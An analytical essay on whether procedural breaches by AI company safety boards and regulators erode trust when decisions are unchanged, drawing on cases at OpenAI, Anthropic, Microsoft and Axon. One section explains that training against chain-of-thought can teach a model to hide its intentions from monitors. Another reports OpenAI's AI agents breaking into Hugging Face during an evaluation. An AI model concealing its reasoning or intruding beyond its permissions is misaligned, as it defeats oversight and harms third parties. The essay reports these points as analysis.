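# Why procedural violations matter in AI safety decision bodies even when outcomes are unchanged

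## What counts as a breach that changed nothing, and which bodies are concerned

Companies that build advanced AI models leave decisions about training and releasing them to committees, boards and named officers, who work by written procedures. Most of these procedures are in a safety framework, a company's published rules for testing, safeguarding and releasing its models. Laws in California and the European Union now back parts of these frameworks. A decision body is any committee, board, panel or named officer whose approval or advice a rule requires before a decision about AI risk. A procedural breach is a failure to follow a rule on how to decide, such as skipping a review or not declaring a conflict of interest.

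Suppose a company's framework requires it to test its models for dangerous abilities every three months, and one round finishes three days late. The results are unremarkable, and the company releases what it would have released anyway. Something close to this has happened. In October 2024 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed a three-day overrun and judged the risk minimal. The delay was short, but the company broke a rule that it had written and published. The reaction to such a lapse may matter more than the lapse. If everyone ignores it, people may come to trust the body responsible less and then follow its rules less carefully.

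### What makes a breach harmless

A breach is harmless if the body reached the result it would have reached without the breach. The term "harmless" describes only the result, and leaves open the disputed question of whether such a breach does other damage, for instance to trust.

The definition compares a body's actual decision with the one it would have made had it followed its rules. Whether things turned out well is a separate question. Suppose a committee skips a security review and approves a model, and the review would have delayed the model for a month to fix a flaw. The breach changed the decision even if nobody ever exploits the flaw. Now suppose a committee breaks its rules and approves a model that later does great damage. If it would have approved the model on the same evidence while following its rules, the breach was harmless in the defined sense.

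Whether a breach changed nothing also depends on how finely the result is described. Approval with an extra safeguard is a different result from plain approval, so skipping a review that would have added the safeguard changed the result, even if the release would have gone ahead either way. But if shifting a release by a few hours also counted as a different result, almost no breach would qualify as having changed nothing. It seems sensible to count only differences that affect risk.

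The effect of a breach is often unknown. If the committee kept no minutes, or if the absent reviewer was the member most likely to object, anyone who calls the breach harmless or decisive is guessing.

A company that changes its rules by the proper procedure does not commit a breach, even if the change looks like one. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its safety framework and stopped promising to hold its own models' risk to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. A commenter in the online discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* called the move from an unconditional to a conditional policy "massive". Such a change may well damage trust more than a late test does, but a breach means that someone ignored a rule still in force. An amendment also does not undo earlier breaches. Anthropic lengthened its testing interval to six months when it disclosed the overrun, but the late tests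 were still late under the old rule.

Other rules are too vague for anyone to say whether a breach took place. In its *Preparedness Framework*, its main safety framework, OpenAI committed to review and possibly update the document at least once a year. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that campaigns over OpenAI's corporate restructuring, pointed out in September 2026 that the text had not changed for 17 months and no longer matched the company's structure. But a review that led to no changes would satisfy the commitment, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether OpenAI held one.

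### Who decides, and what they can stop

At Anthropic the key figure is an employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect from July 8, 2026, the officer approves development and deployment decisions, reviews major contracts, decides how to interpret the policy and receives reports of violations. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, took the post in October 2024. Every three to six months Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its models, and the officer and the chief executive make the final decision on whether its risk assessment is adequate and on the plans that follow from it. They approve the report before sending it, with their decisions and the internal feedback, to the board of directors and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose some of its directors.

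The board and the Trust are usually told about a decision but do not make it. Both must approve the report, however, when the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the dangers that other companies' models already create. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* lists this requirement among the extra commitments for special cases. The Trust can also demand an outside review and must agree to the choice of reviewers. The board approves changes to the policy after consulting the Trust.

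Two smaller provisions are directly relevant to harmless breaches. About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it kept its main procedural commitments, which focuses "on procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Staff may also report suspected violations, anonymously if they like. The board gets a quarterly update on all such reports, but Anthropic promises to notify it promptly only if a report proves true and involves a material safety risk. The board would therefore normally learn of a harmless breach in the quarterly update.

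Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group, drawn from the company's leaders, recommends safeguards but cannot block anything. Top management accepts or rejects its recommendations, and a board-level Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions and can block them. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025 into a for-profit corporation under a nonprofit's control, the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) placed the committee in the nonprofit and confirmed its power to halt a release even where the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, sits on the nonprofit's board but not the corporation's, whose meetings he may attend as an observer. The nonprofit must notify the Attorney General before any material change to the committee's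 authority. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) records that Delaware, which also had to clear the reorganisation, set a similar condition that within a year at least two nonprofit directors, including the committee's chair, must not serve on the corporation's board.

According to Not For Private Gain, a coalition critical of OpenAI, Kolter testified in court that the committee had twice formally asked the company to delay a model, and that its requests for more data had held up others. The coalition also found no public sign that the nonprofit has any staff dedicated to oversight, though the committee consists of part-time directors. The committee has since gained a specialist, Christiano (2026), who announced in September in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that he would serve on it and hoped to provide expertise. Part-time directors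 depend heavily on what the company shows them, so they could easily miss a breach in how employees prepare the committee's papers.

These arrangements are changing. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet Californian and European law. Material changes to it go to the committee and to the board of the company's Irish subsidiary. Failing to follow this document can bring penalties in California, while failing to follow the Preparedness Framework, where its requirements are stricter, may bring only criticism. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the Preparedness Framework was due for revision too. It is also disputed who does the underlying work. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, described a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team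 in July, which OpenAI denies. In November the company announced a pilot in which assessors from four outside organisations work inside it. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for disputes and conflicts of interest, and people can breach these too.

Google DeepMind and Microsoft make the equivalent decisions internally. Under the February 2025 version of DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, a response plan goes to internal councils, such as the AGI Safety Council, once a model reaches an alert threshold. Under Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework, also from February 2025, executive officers or their delegates make the final decision on deployment.

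Public bodies mostly act after a company has decided. The EU's AI Act of 2024 makes the AI Office, part of the European Commission, responsible for supervising general-purpose models. A scientific panel of independent experts advises the office and can send it a formal alert about a model that seems to pose a systemic risk. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model, require a provider to reduce a risk, and restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. California's frontier AI transparency law, SB 53, gives regulators less power. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, and the state's Attorney General can sue for civil penalties. The emergency office can't approve or stop a release, so it is a decision body only in a loose sense, but a company that files a report late or not at all still commits a procedural breach.

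### Fair procedure, and which part of it a breach offends

Psychologists use the term "procedural justice" for how fair people think a decision-making process is. They distinguish it from outcome favourability, which is how far the decision gives a person what they wanted.

The research began in the early 1970s with simulated lawsuits, in which the psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker varied who controlled the presentation of evidence and who controlled the verdict. Bobocel and Gosse's *Procedural Justice* recounts that disputants preferred procedures that let them present their own case, even when a third party kept full control of the verdict, because they thought those procedures were fairer. Thibaut and Walker attributed this to self-interest, since control over the process gives people indirect influence over the outcome.

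In 1980, the social psychologist Gerald Leventhal proposed six criteria by which people judge a procedure. It should treat people alike and stay the same over time (consistency), keep out self-interest and fixed preconceptions (lack of bias), use good information (accuracy), allow mistakes to be reversed (correctability), reflect the concerns of everyone affected (representation) and fit accepted moral standards (ethicality). Much of this was speculation at the time, but later studies, many of them in workplaces, have largely supported the list. Bobocel and Gosse note, however, that how much each criterion matters depends on the setting.

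The common kinds of breach line up with the list roughly as follows.

| Kind of breach | Example | Criterion it chiefly offends |
|---|---|---|
| Missed deadline | A team finishes a required evaluation three days late. | Consistency |
| Skipped review | A board approves a release without the security assessment its rules call for. | Accuracy |
| Incomplete papers | Staff leave a failed test out of the file the committee reads. | Accuracy |
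| Undeclared conflict of interest | A reviewer owns shares in the company and does not mention it. | Lack of bias |
| Wrong decision-maker | Two executives approve a plan that needed the trustees' consent. | Representation |
| Missing record | A committee approves a model and keeps no note of its reasons. | Correctability |
| Ignored objection | An officer never opens a staff member's formal report of a violation. | Correctability |
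| Concealment | An officer backdates a signature to hide a late review. | Ethicality |

Matching breaches to Leventhal's criteria is a matter of judgement, because he had pay and prizes in mind, not model releases. In a way every breach violates consistency, because someone applied the rule on one occasion and not on another. A missed deadline may seem minor because it often violates no other criterion. If the criteria carry separate weight, an undeclared shareholding should reduce trust in a body more than a late test does, even when neither changed the decision.

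In 1988, Allan Lind and Tom Tyler challenged the view that people value fair procedure only out of self-interest. They argued that people take the way an authority treats them as a sign of their standing in the group, so they value fair procedure for its own sake. If people care about procedure only as a route to better outcomes, a breach that changed no outcome gives them little to object to, apart from the worry that the next breach will change one. If they care about standing, the breach counts against the body immediately. Lind and Tyler thought both motives operate together. They also expected procedure to shape people's long-run view of an institution and outcomes to shape their satisfaction with a single decision, so someone could be content with a release and still think less of the board that approved it.

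In Tyler's theory, fair treatment leads people to regard an authority as legitimate, meaning they believe it has the right to decide and that others ought to obey it. People who believe this then follow the authority's rules even when they disapprove of them. Tyler and Lind set out the first step in a 1992 model of authority, and Tyler's book *Why People Obey the Law* (1990) argued for the second. Applied in reverse, the theory predicts what critics of lenient treatment fear, which is that a breach will look unfair, the body will lose legitimacy, and people will obey it less. Each step needs separate evidence. The early studies covered disputants, employees, students and citizens who had met the police, all of whom had a personal stake in how they were treated. Hardly anyone affected by a model release ever appears before the board that approves it, so the theory fits a company's staff better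 than it fits the public.

Legitimacy in Tyler's sense is a belief that researchers can measure with a survey. Political theorists often use the word differently. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, calls a governance decision legitimate when the reasons for it are accessible to the people it binds and could justify it to them. A safety board that fails this test could still have the public's confidence, though it might lose that confidence once someone asks for the reasons.

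### Whose trust is at stake

Trust is the expectation that a body will act competently and honestly when nobody can check it. Five audiences may or may not trust a body, and some see far more of its work than others.

Committee members see the breach itself, and a member whose required review went unread has less reason to prepare carefully for the next meeting. Staff may also notice a breach. Anthropic shares unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, many of whom would know if the described procedure had not taken place. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and Safety Advisory Group in October 2026, after the company had dismissed them. They are parties to a dispute, and their letter concerns the treatment of employees rather than a release decision, but Leventhal would have recognised their complaint.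 They wrote that conduct that was normal a month earlier had become grounds for dismissal, so that colleagues were "left guessing where the line is".

Rival companies have a more practical interest. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with comparably capable models can show it has contained catastrophic risk, Anthropic has promised to match their overall risk reduction, delaying its own models if necessary. A rival's unreliable records make that evidence harder to get, regardless of how good its safeguards are.

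Regulators rely heavily on what companies tell and promise them. The California Attorney General agreed not to oppose OpenAI's reorganisation "expressly and solely relying upon" facts and undertakings that OpenAI supplied. An official in that position may reasonably treat a company's breach of a small undertaking as evidence that it might also break larger ones.

The public sees the least, since it has only redacted reports, press coverage and whatever comes out in court. When Christiano joined OpenAI's committee, he urged the rest of the world to judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". Outsiders cannot verify most of what a safety board does, so someone who learns of one late evaluation has to guess how many other rules the company kept.

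## Recorded breaches at AI companies and regulators

Outsiders usually learn of a breach because the company disclosed it, a witness described it in court, or someone compared the dates in two published documents. All of these sources are biased. A company has reason to minimize its own lapse, and a witness called by its opponent in a lawsuit may exaggerate it.

### Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India

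Microsoft has invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and builds its models into products such as the Bing search engine. In a paper for the UK AI Safety Summit, Microsoft (2023) said the two companies had agreed on capability levels that triggered a review before one of these models was first released or later used in a product. A joint Deployment Safety Board carried out the review, using staff records of how they had tested the model and reduced its risks. The board's processes dated back to 2021, and Microsoft gave GPT-4 as an example of a model that had been through them.

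Before that review, Microsoft had quietly tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India in 2022, without the joint board's clearance and against OpenAI's advice. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026) summarises this account, which Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in The New Yorker in April 2026 after more than 100 interviews. Tasha McCauley, then a director of OpenAI, heard about the test informally after a board meeting at which the chief executive, Sam Altman, had not mentioned it. According to the summary, Microsoft also kept the test from OpenAI's leadership, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI having advised against it. Someone at OpenAI evidently knew of the plan, but it is unclear who.

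Microsoft now admits that the test took place. Its spokesman Frank Shaw first told The New York Times that GPT-4 was not involved, and the company confirmed GPT-4's involvement only after The New Yorker's article appeared. The claim that the test bypassed the board rests on the magazine's investigation and on witnesses in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial in spring 2026. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competitor, xAI, accused Altman and others of abandoning OpenAI's charitable mission.

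Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI from 2021 to 2024, testified at the trial in May that the model had posed little risk but that the precedent mattered. Her testimony is a direct statement of the worry about harmless breaches, but it does not establish that this breach was harmless. That depends on what the board would have decided. Since OpenAI had advised against the test, a joint board might well have refused it, delayed it or insisted on telling users.

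It is also not certain that the Indian test turned out well. In February 2023 Bing's chatbot told a New York Times columnist that its name was Sydney and that it loved him. Fortune (2023) reported that users in India seemed to have met similar behaviour months earlier, and that one complained of disturbing replies in November 2022. Microsoft said at the time that the chat feature had used "earlier models", so those replies may not have come from GPT-4. But the company at first denied that GPT-4 was in the Indian test, so its account of which model was running there is less reliable.

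Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, said that the incident was "kind of completely ignored". The joint board continued to operate, and a year later Microsoft presented it to the British government as a model of early caution.

### The exemption Altman is said to have invented

Peters (2026), in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*, reported a separate episode that Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer until 2024, described under oath in a recorded deposition that the jury watched. Murati said Altman told her that OpenAI's legal department had decided a new GPT model did not need to go through the Deployment Safety Board. She checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined the company as its general counsel, and found that what Kwon and Altman said "were not the same thing." Asked whether Altman had told her the truth, she answered no. To be safe, she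 made sure the model went through the board.

By Murati's account, the board did review the model, so nobody completed a breach. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, instead put it to a witness that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo, apparently the same model, without a safety review and had told others that it didn't need one. Piedmont Exedra explained that these were facts Molo hoped to prove. *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), a second report of Murati's evidence, covers the false exemption but leaves open whether the review took place. Murati's version seems more likely, because she was in a position to know and because a completed review makes her story less dramatic.

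Press reports have mixed up the two episodes. According to a Business Insider report, reproduced as Sarkari Forms' *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*, McCauley testified that Altman wrongly claimed legal clearance for GPT-4 Turbo before its launch in India. GPT-4 Turbo came out in November 2023, about a year after the Indian test. Either McCauley or the reporter probably merged the two, and anyone who cites the merged version will count two separate incidents as one breach, when only one of them clearly involved a skipped review.

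Altman answered the attacks on his honesty in general terms. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* quotes him testifying, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." When Molo asked whether he was completely trustworthy, he said "I believe so" (Bloomberg, *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, 2026). OpenAI argued that the lawsuit was mainly an attempt to weaken a competitor. The jury sided with OpenAI, and Musk said he would appeal (KTVU, *Live updates*, 2026). The jury was deciding Musk's claims about the charity, so the verdict does not settle whether Altman misreported what the lawyers had said. The witnesses had interests too, since Murati now runs a rival company.

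Molo also asked David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, to suppose that Altman had released the model unreviewed and misled colleagues about it. Schizer said that a nonprofit's board could not accept that conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. He was Musk's paid expert, at $1,500 an hour, and was judging assumed facts. Microsoft's lawyer objected that he knew nothing about AI. Schizer replied that he did not need to know about AI to say what a board's duties are, and on this narrow point he seems right. However, his opinion about what a board ought to tolerate is not evidence of what happens to a board that tolerates such conduct.

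Several insiders said they had lost trust. Murati complained of "Sam saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another", in testimony quoted by Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). McCauley testified that directors had "real doubts" about whether they could believe the chief executive, and that the board was hearing of a toxic culture in which other people copied his dishonesty. Her second-hand account is the closest thing in the trial record to evidence that misconduct spread, though it concerns lying more than skipped reviews.

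The lying makes this episode poor evidence about the effects of breaking procedure. Had Altman said openly that he wanted to skip the review because the new model was a minor update, Murati might have disagreed with him but trusted him as much as before. She objected to his false statement about the lawyers. Contrary to the usual fear about lost trust, her distrust led her to check what Altman had said, and the model got its review as a result.

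### Anthropic's late and weak tests

In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had exceeded its three-month testing interval by three days, one of several lapses it found when it first reviewed its own compliance. Its policy at the time also required the tests to leave a buffer, so that a model would trigger a warning well before it became dangerous, since it might improve before the next round. Anthropic admitted that one test was not designed for the required buffer and that it had run some tests without standard elicitation techniques. These techniques draw out a model's best performance, for example by letting it reason step by step or by taking the best of several attempts.

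Anthropic argued that the risk was minimal because its staff had used the three extra days to improve the tests and the models were still well short of the dangerous thresholds. Nobody disputes the facts, because the company volunteered them, but the company itself also judged that the lapses did not matter.

That judgement is easy to accept for the delay, but harder for the elicitation. These tests check whether a model can do something dangerous, and a model tested without standard techniques may look weaker than it is. This kind of breach therefore damages the evidence that someone would use to call it harmless. A missing buffer causes a similar problem, because a reassuring result is then less reliable for the months until the next test. Anthropic's reply that the scores were far from the thresholds is a good one if the gap was much larger than any increase better elicitation could produce.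 An outsider would need to see the scores, and preferably rerun the tests, to be sure.

Anthropic responded by promising to track its compliance better and doubling the interval between rounds. Sympathetic readers will see this as correcting an impractical deadline, while others will see a company relaxing a limit after missing it. Both readings fit the facts, and there is no survey of staff or outsiders from before and after the disclosure to show which was more common.

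### Whether the Mythos risk discussion was late

In April 2026, people disagreed about whether Anthropic had broken a rule at all. On April 7 the company announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it offered only to selected organisations for defensive security work, and published a discussion of the model's risks. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, then in force, required such a discussion whenever Anthropic publicly deployed a model significantly more capable than those in its latest Risk Report. A separate clause gave Anthropic 30 days to publish one if it determined that a model used only inside the company posed significant risks beyond those of its public models.

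The online post *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* argued that the company had probably broken the public deployment rule. Anthropic's launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google and Microsoft, and by its own account many of them had been using Mythos for several weeks before April 7. More than 40 other organisations had access by the time of the announcement. Anthropic treated the model as released by that date in its own documents, although the general public could not use it. The post argued that if access for these other organisations made the deployment public, then so did the earlier access for companies whose software runs much of the internet.

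Anthropic would be cleared if "public deployment" began on April 7, with the announcement and the wider access, and the earlier period was a limited research trial. The policy did not define "public deployment". The post found the distinction unprincipled, but it isn't absurd, because a confidential trial with about a dozen partners is not public in the ordinary sense. However, a trial with about 50 partners is not obviously public either, which complicates this defense.

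It is even less clear whether Anthropic broke the 30-day rule. Anthropic began using Mythos internally on February 24. If it had determined that day that the model posed significant extra risks, the discussion would have been due in late March. But the 30 days began only when Anthropic made that determination, and the policy set no deadline for making it. If Anthropic made it after March 8, April 7 was early enough. It is also unclear whether the extra risks were significant. Anthropic rated the risk of misaligned behaviour as "very low, but higher than for previous models", which may or may not count as "significant". When the post's author asked Claude Opus 4.6, one of Anthropic's own models, its answer was that there was a strong case for a violation, but the author was less sure.

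Nothing suggests that an earlier discussion would have changed the decision to release Mythos. But it could have given outsiders a few weeks to object while only the first partners had access, which is one reason to publish such a discussion. The post's author thought the details mattered little for catastrophic risk, except as a sign of "an organizational inability to create and follow a checklist". The author was criticizing competence and did not accuse anyone of hiding anything. The author already had little faith in the policy, and would have had little even in its first version, so the post is weak evidence that this lapse lowered anyone's trust.

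### Model reasoning exposed during training

Anthropic drew heavier criticism for a technical error it disclosed in its risk update for Mythos. In about 8% of training episodes, the system that scored Mythos could see its chain of thought, the reasoning that models like it write out before they answer. Safety researchers want to read this reasoning for signs that a model intends to misbehave. Developers therefore try not to reward or punish a model for what it writes there, because a model that gets better scores for nicer-looking reasoning may learn to hide its intentions.

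Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that the same error had affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Near the end of Opus 4.6's training, a different error had exposed a much smaller share of its reasoning, under 0.01% of samples, to the scoring system. Claude Opus 4's reasoning had also been exposed, apparently because Anthropic had not made clear internally whether it wanted to avoid this.

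This is a borderline case. Engineers failed to carry out an intended practice, but no committee skipped a vote, and the critics do not point to a clause in Anthropic's safety framework that forbade the exposure. It is also doubtful that the error changed nothing, because the training may have altered the model. Redwood Research called the failure directly harmful, arguing that people now have less reason to believe that the model's written reasoning reflects its intentions. But one of the post's contributors, Ryan, guessed that these accidents were not the main reason Claude models reveal less of their thinking than OpenAI's do. The post also noted that Anthropic's risk assessment did not rely much on this kind of monitoring, so the error did little to weaken the company's stated case for release.

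The critics cared more that the error had been repeated. They estimated that a few hours of work would have revealed it in the earlier models, and that a couple of person-weeks would have produced a process to catch most such errors before training. Checking 100 random samples of what the scoring system received would probably have revealed the 8% problem. They argued that outsiders would find it harder to believe Anthropic's more complicated assurances if it could not reliably carry out a simple precaution.

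Yet the same people thanked Anthropic for reporting the errors and said this openness helped with trust. They also did not treat the incidents as typical of the company's safety work, because it seemed to take more care over the things its safety case relied on. The disclosure gave them reason to think less of Anthropic's competence but more of its honesty, which a single question about trust in the company would not have shown.

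### A rule changed by the proper procedure

Anthropic, by contrast, changed a rule rather than breaking one when it moved to a conditional policy in February 2026, with version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It argued that one developer's pause would achieve little if less careful rivals carried on. Some critics in the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* still said they trusted the company less.

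They had treated the old promise as binding, and a properly approved amendment disappointed them much as a broken rule would have. If people lose trust when a company follows its procedure to weaken a commitment, then the trust lost after breaches in the other cases may also come from what the company did and have little to do with how it did it. A company that can rewrite an awkward rule also has less need to break it, so a clean compliance record may partly reflect how easily the company can change its rules.

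### Altman's removal and Axon's ethics board

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying that he "was not consistently candid" with it. Helen Toner, one of the four directors who approved the decision, later said on a podcast that Altman had withheld information for years and that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter (Fortune, 2024). Former directors repeated the general charge under oath in 2026, citing concerns about his honesty and his resistance to oversight. Altman denies being dishonest.

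The board's own procedure was poor. OpenAI later hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the events and published a summary of the firm's conclusions in March 2024. WilmerHale found that the directors had acted quickly, without warning key stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to answer their concerns. It also found that the board had acted within its broad discretion, though Altman's conduct had not required his removal. The procedure was unfair, but it was probably not a breach in the strict sense, because the summary identified no rule that required the board to give notice or a hearing.

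The decision lasted five days. Employees protested, Microsoft intervened, and Altman returned. Courthouse News reported that three of the four directors who had voted to remove him left the board. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, called the handling of the affair "amateur city". Some of the testimony is consistent with the idea that the missing hearing destroyed the board's legitimacy. Murati criticised the board's decision even though she shared many of its complaints about Altman, and she said that OpenAI had been "at catastrophic risk of falling apart".

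But Campbell told the jury that she signed the employees' letter calling for Altman's return because she feared the staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety. Her reason had nothing to do with whether the board had treated Altman fairly. Other employees may have been protecting their jobs or their shares. If the board had held a proper hearing, it might have had a stronger case to put to them, but nobody can say how many would have changed their minds.

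Axon, which makes Taser stun weapons, had set up an AI ethics board of outside experts to advise it on new products. In spring 2022 the board voted eight to four against even a limited police trial of drones armed with Tasers. A few weeks later, after the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced that it was developing such drones to stop attacks in schools. The board had not had a proper chance to consider this much broader plan. Nine members resigned, and Axon paused the project.

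The members who resigned had clearly lost trust in Axon, but they also opposed the product. Axon's chief executive was free to reject their advice, so the company might have gone ahead even after a full consultation, and some of them might have resigned anyway. By announcing the plan first, Axon denied them the chance to advise on it before the public heard of it, which was most of what they had joined to do. Of all the cases, this one shows most plainly how bypassing a body can harm a company, but the members were reacting to the decision itself as well as to how Axon made it.

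### Regulators and the law

The record for public bodies is much thinner because the laws are new. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models only in August 2026. Regulators have had little time to commit breaches of their own, let alone for anyone to investigate them.

SB 53 obliges large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. In an early allegation under the law, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said in February 2026 that OpenAI had failed to follow its framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had classed the model as a high cybersecurity risk. The group said the framework therefore required safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself, and that OpenAI had released it without them. OpenAI said that it had complied. It said the framework's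 wording was ambiguous and the safeguards applied only if such a model could also act independently for long periods, which OpenAI's tests did not indicate.

As in the Mythos dispute, a company wrote a rule, outsiders read it in the natural way, and the company then said it had meant something narrower. The company may well be telling the truth. But if a company decides what its own rules mean, outsiders will find it difficult to establish any breach that it doesn't admit. SB 53 at least gives California's Attorney General a way to test such a reading in court. Since May OpenAI has kept its legal commitments in a separate document, so anyone making a similar complaint today would first have to work out which document the company had breached.

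California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on November 16, 2026, is a poor test of whether procedural breaches matter when they do no harm. It arose from a July incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. According to the Los Angeles Times, the complaint alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. That claim can succeed even if OpenAI followed every internal procedure. The break-in also did damage, so a procedural lapse that contributed to it would not have been harmless.

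The closest European finding concerns laws on subjects other than AI. In November 2025 the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, found maladministration in how the Commission had prepared three urgent proposals, on corporate sustainability, farm policy and migrant smuggling. The Commission cited urgency for departing from its own rules on consulting the public and assessing impacts, but had not properly justified doing so. AI regulators are likely to use the same excuse, because the technology moves faster than a normal consultation. The finding does not show whether the Commission's proposals would have been different after a full consultation.

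### How far the cases can be trusted as evidence

Very few of these episodes combine a clear breach with an unchanged result.

| Case | Did anyone break a rule? | Was the result the same? | What people said about trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 test in India | Yes, according to journalists and witnesses; Microsoft admits the test | Unknown | Campbell worried about the precedent |
| Claimed exemption at OpenAI | Probably not, if Murati's account is right | Yes, on her account | Murati and directors doubted Altman's word |
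| Anthropic's three-day delay | Yes, by its own admission | Yes, in the company's judgement | No measurement |
| Anthropic's weak elicitation | Yes, by its own admission | Probably, but the breach weakened the evidence | No measurement |
| Mythos risk discussion | Disputed | Probably | One critic doubted Anthropic's competence |
| Exposed model reasoning | No committee rule | Possibly not | Less faith in competence, some credit for honesty |
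| Policy version 3.0 | No | Does not apply | Some critics trusted Anthropic less |
| Altman's removal | Probably not | Unknown; the board's decision collapsed in five days | Many employees opposed the board |
| Axon's drones | The company bypassed its advisers | Unknown; Axon then paused the project | Nine advisers resigned |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Disputed | Unknown | The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law |

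Anthropic's three-day delay is the only one of these breaches that clearly fits the definition of harmless, and the evidence for that comes from the company. It also seems to have caused the least anger, perhaps because people forgive small lapses, because they forgive lapses a company admits, or because few of them noticed.

These cases are a biased sample because they include only breaches that became public. Anthropic appears so often partly because it publishes more about its own mistakes than most developers do, and ranking companies by known breaches would penalize it for that. Breaches at a company that discloses nothing and is never sued do not appear at all. The public record will overstate the damage breaches do if most harmless ones go unnoticed, and understate it if bad habits grow when breaches stay hidden.

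These cases also lack a comparison group. To measure how a breach affects trust, a researcher would want to compare similar decisions by similar bodies, some of which followed their procedures and some of which did not, and survey the same people before and after. Hardly anyone in these cases reacted to a procedural lapse alone. At OpenAI, the alleged breaches coincided with a shift towards commercial products and later with the closure of Campbell's safety team, either of which could have driven people away.

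## The view that fair procedure is owed whatever the result

Some people object to harmless breaches without predicting any loss of trust, as the law professor David Schizer did in his testimony for Musk. Legal scholars have defended the more general position that a body owes certain people a fair procedure and wrongs them by withholding it, even if it then reaches the right decision.

### Crummey's argument

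Conor Crummey's *Why Fair Procedures Always Make a Difference* (2020) argues against a rule that took effect in England in 2015, under which judges must normally refuse a remedy for an unlawful official decision if the result would very probably have been much the same anyway. Suppose the law requires a council to consult residents before approving a shopping mall, and the council approves it without consulting them. If the judge thinks the council would almost certainly have approved the mall after a consultation, the residents will normally get no remedy.

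Crummey first makes the best case he can for the rule. Its central premise, which he calls the narrow instrumental view, is that fair procedures are valuable only because they lead to the right results. If so, a court can overlook a flaw that left the right result in place, because the flaw did not defeat the procedure's purpose. The view is narrow because procedures can be useful in other ways, such as maintaining public confidence. In a famous 1924 case, a court quashed a driver's conviction because the magistrates' clerk belonged to a law firm that was acting against the driver in another matter. The magistrates had not consulted the clerk about the verdict, but the court thought that justice also had to be seen to be done.

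Crummey's main objection is that fair procedures have value in themselves. He imagines John, a prisoner who cannot read. The parole board refuses to hear John in person and tells him to make his case in writing, which he can hardly do, but it releases him anyway. Crummey then supposes that the board decided by tossing a coin, which John won. John has the result he wanted, and perhaps the one he deserved, but he can reasonably resent how the board treated him.

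To explain why, Crummey draws on legal philosophers, including Lon Fuller and Jeremy Waldron, who see citizens as participants in their own government. A state expects people to accept decisions they dislike. It has a better claim to that acceptance if people can regard its decisions as partly their own, which requires officials to listen to them before applying a rule to them. A board that tosses a coin manages John without reasoning with him, and so undermines its own authority to decide his case. Releasing him does not repair this, because he needed a say in the decision as well as his freedom.

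Crummey takes a second argument from the philosopher Seana Shiffrin. A state has to show citizens that it regards them as equals, and it does so by publicly committing itself to fair rules and keeping them. He compares a driver who runs a red light, hits your car and posts you a cheque. The cheque covers the damage, but you may well stay angry until the driver explains and apologises. In the same way, Crummey thinks, a legal system that shields unlawful decisions makes its public commitment to justice look hollow.

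Crummey extends the point to sport. Suppose he plays Roger Federer, and Federer's coaches bribe the umpire. Federer would have won easily without the bribe, but Crummey thinks both players have a grievance if the tennis authorities dismiss it as unimportant. This is the most useful example for thinking about companies, because the tennis authorities are not a state governing its citizens.

Crummey concludes only that an unfair procedure is a *pro tanto* wrong, meaning that it counts against a decision but might be outweighed by other considerations, such as cost. He also limits "unfair" to the senses that public law already recognises, such as failing to consult the people affected, giving no reasons or being biased.

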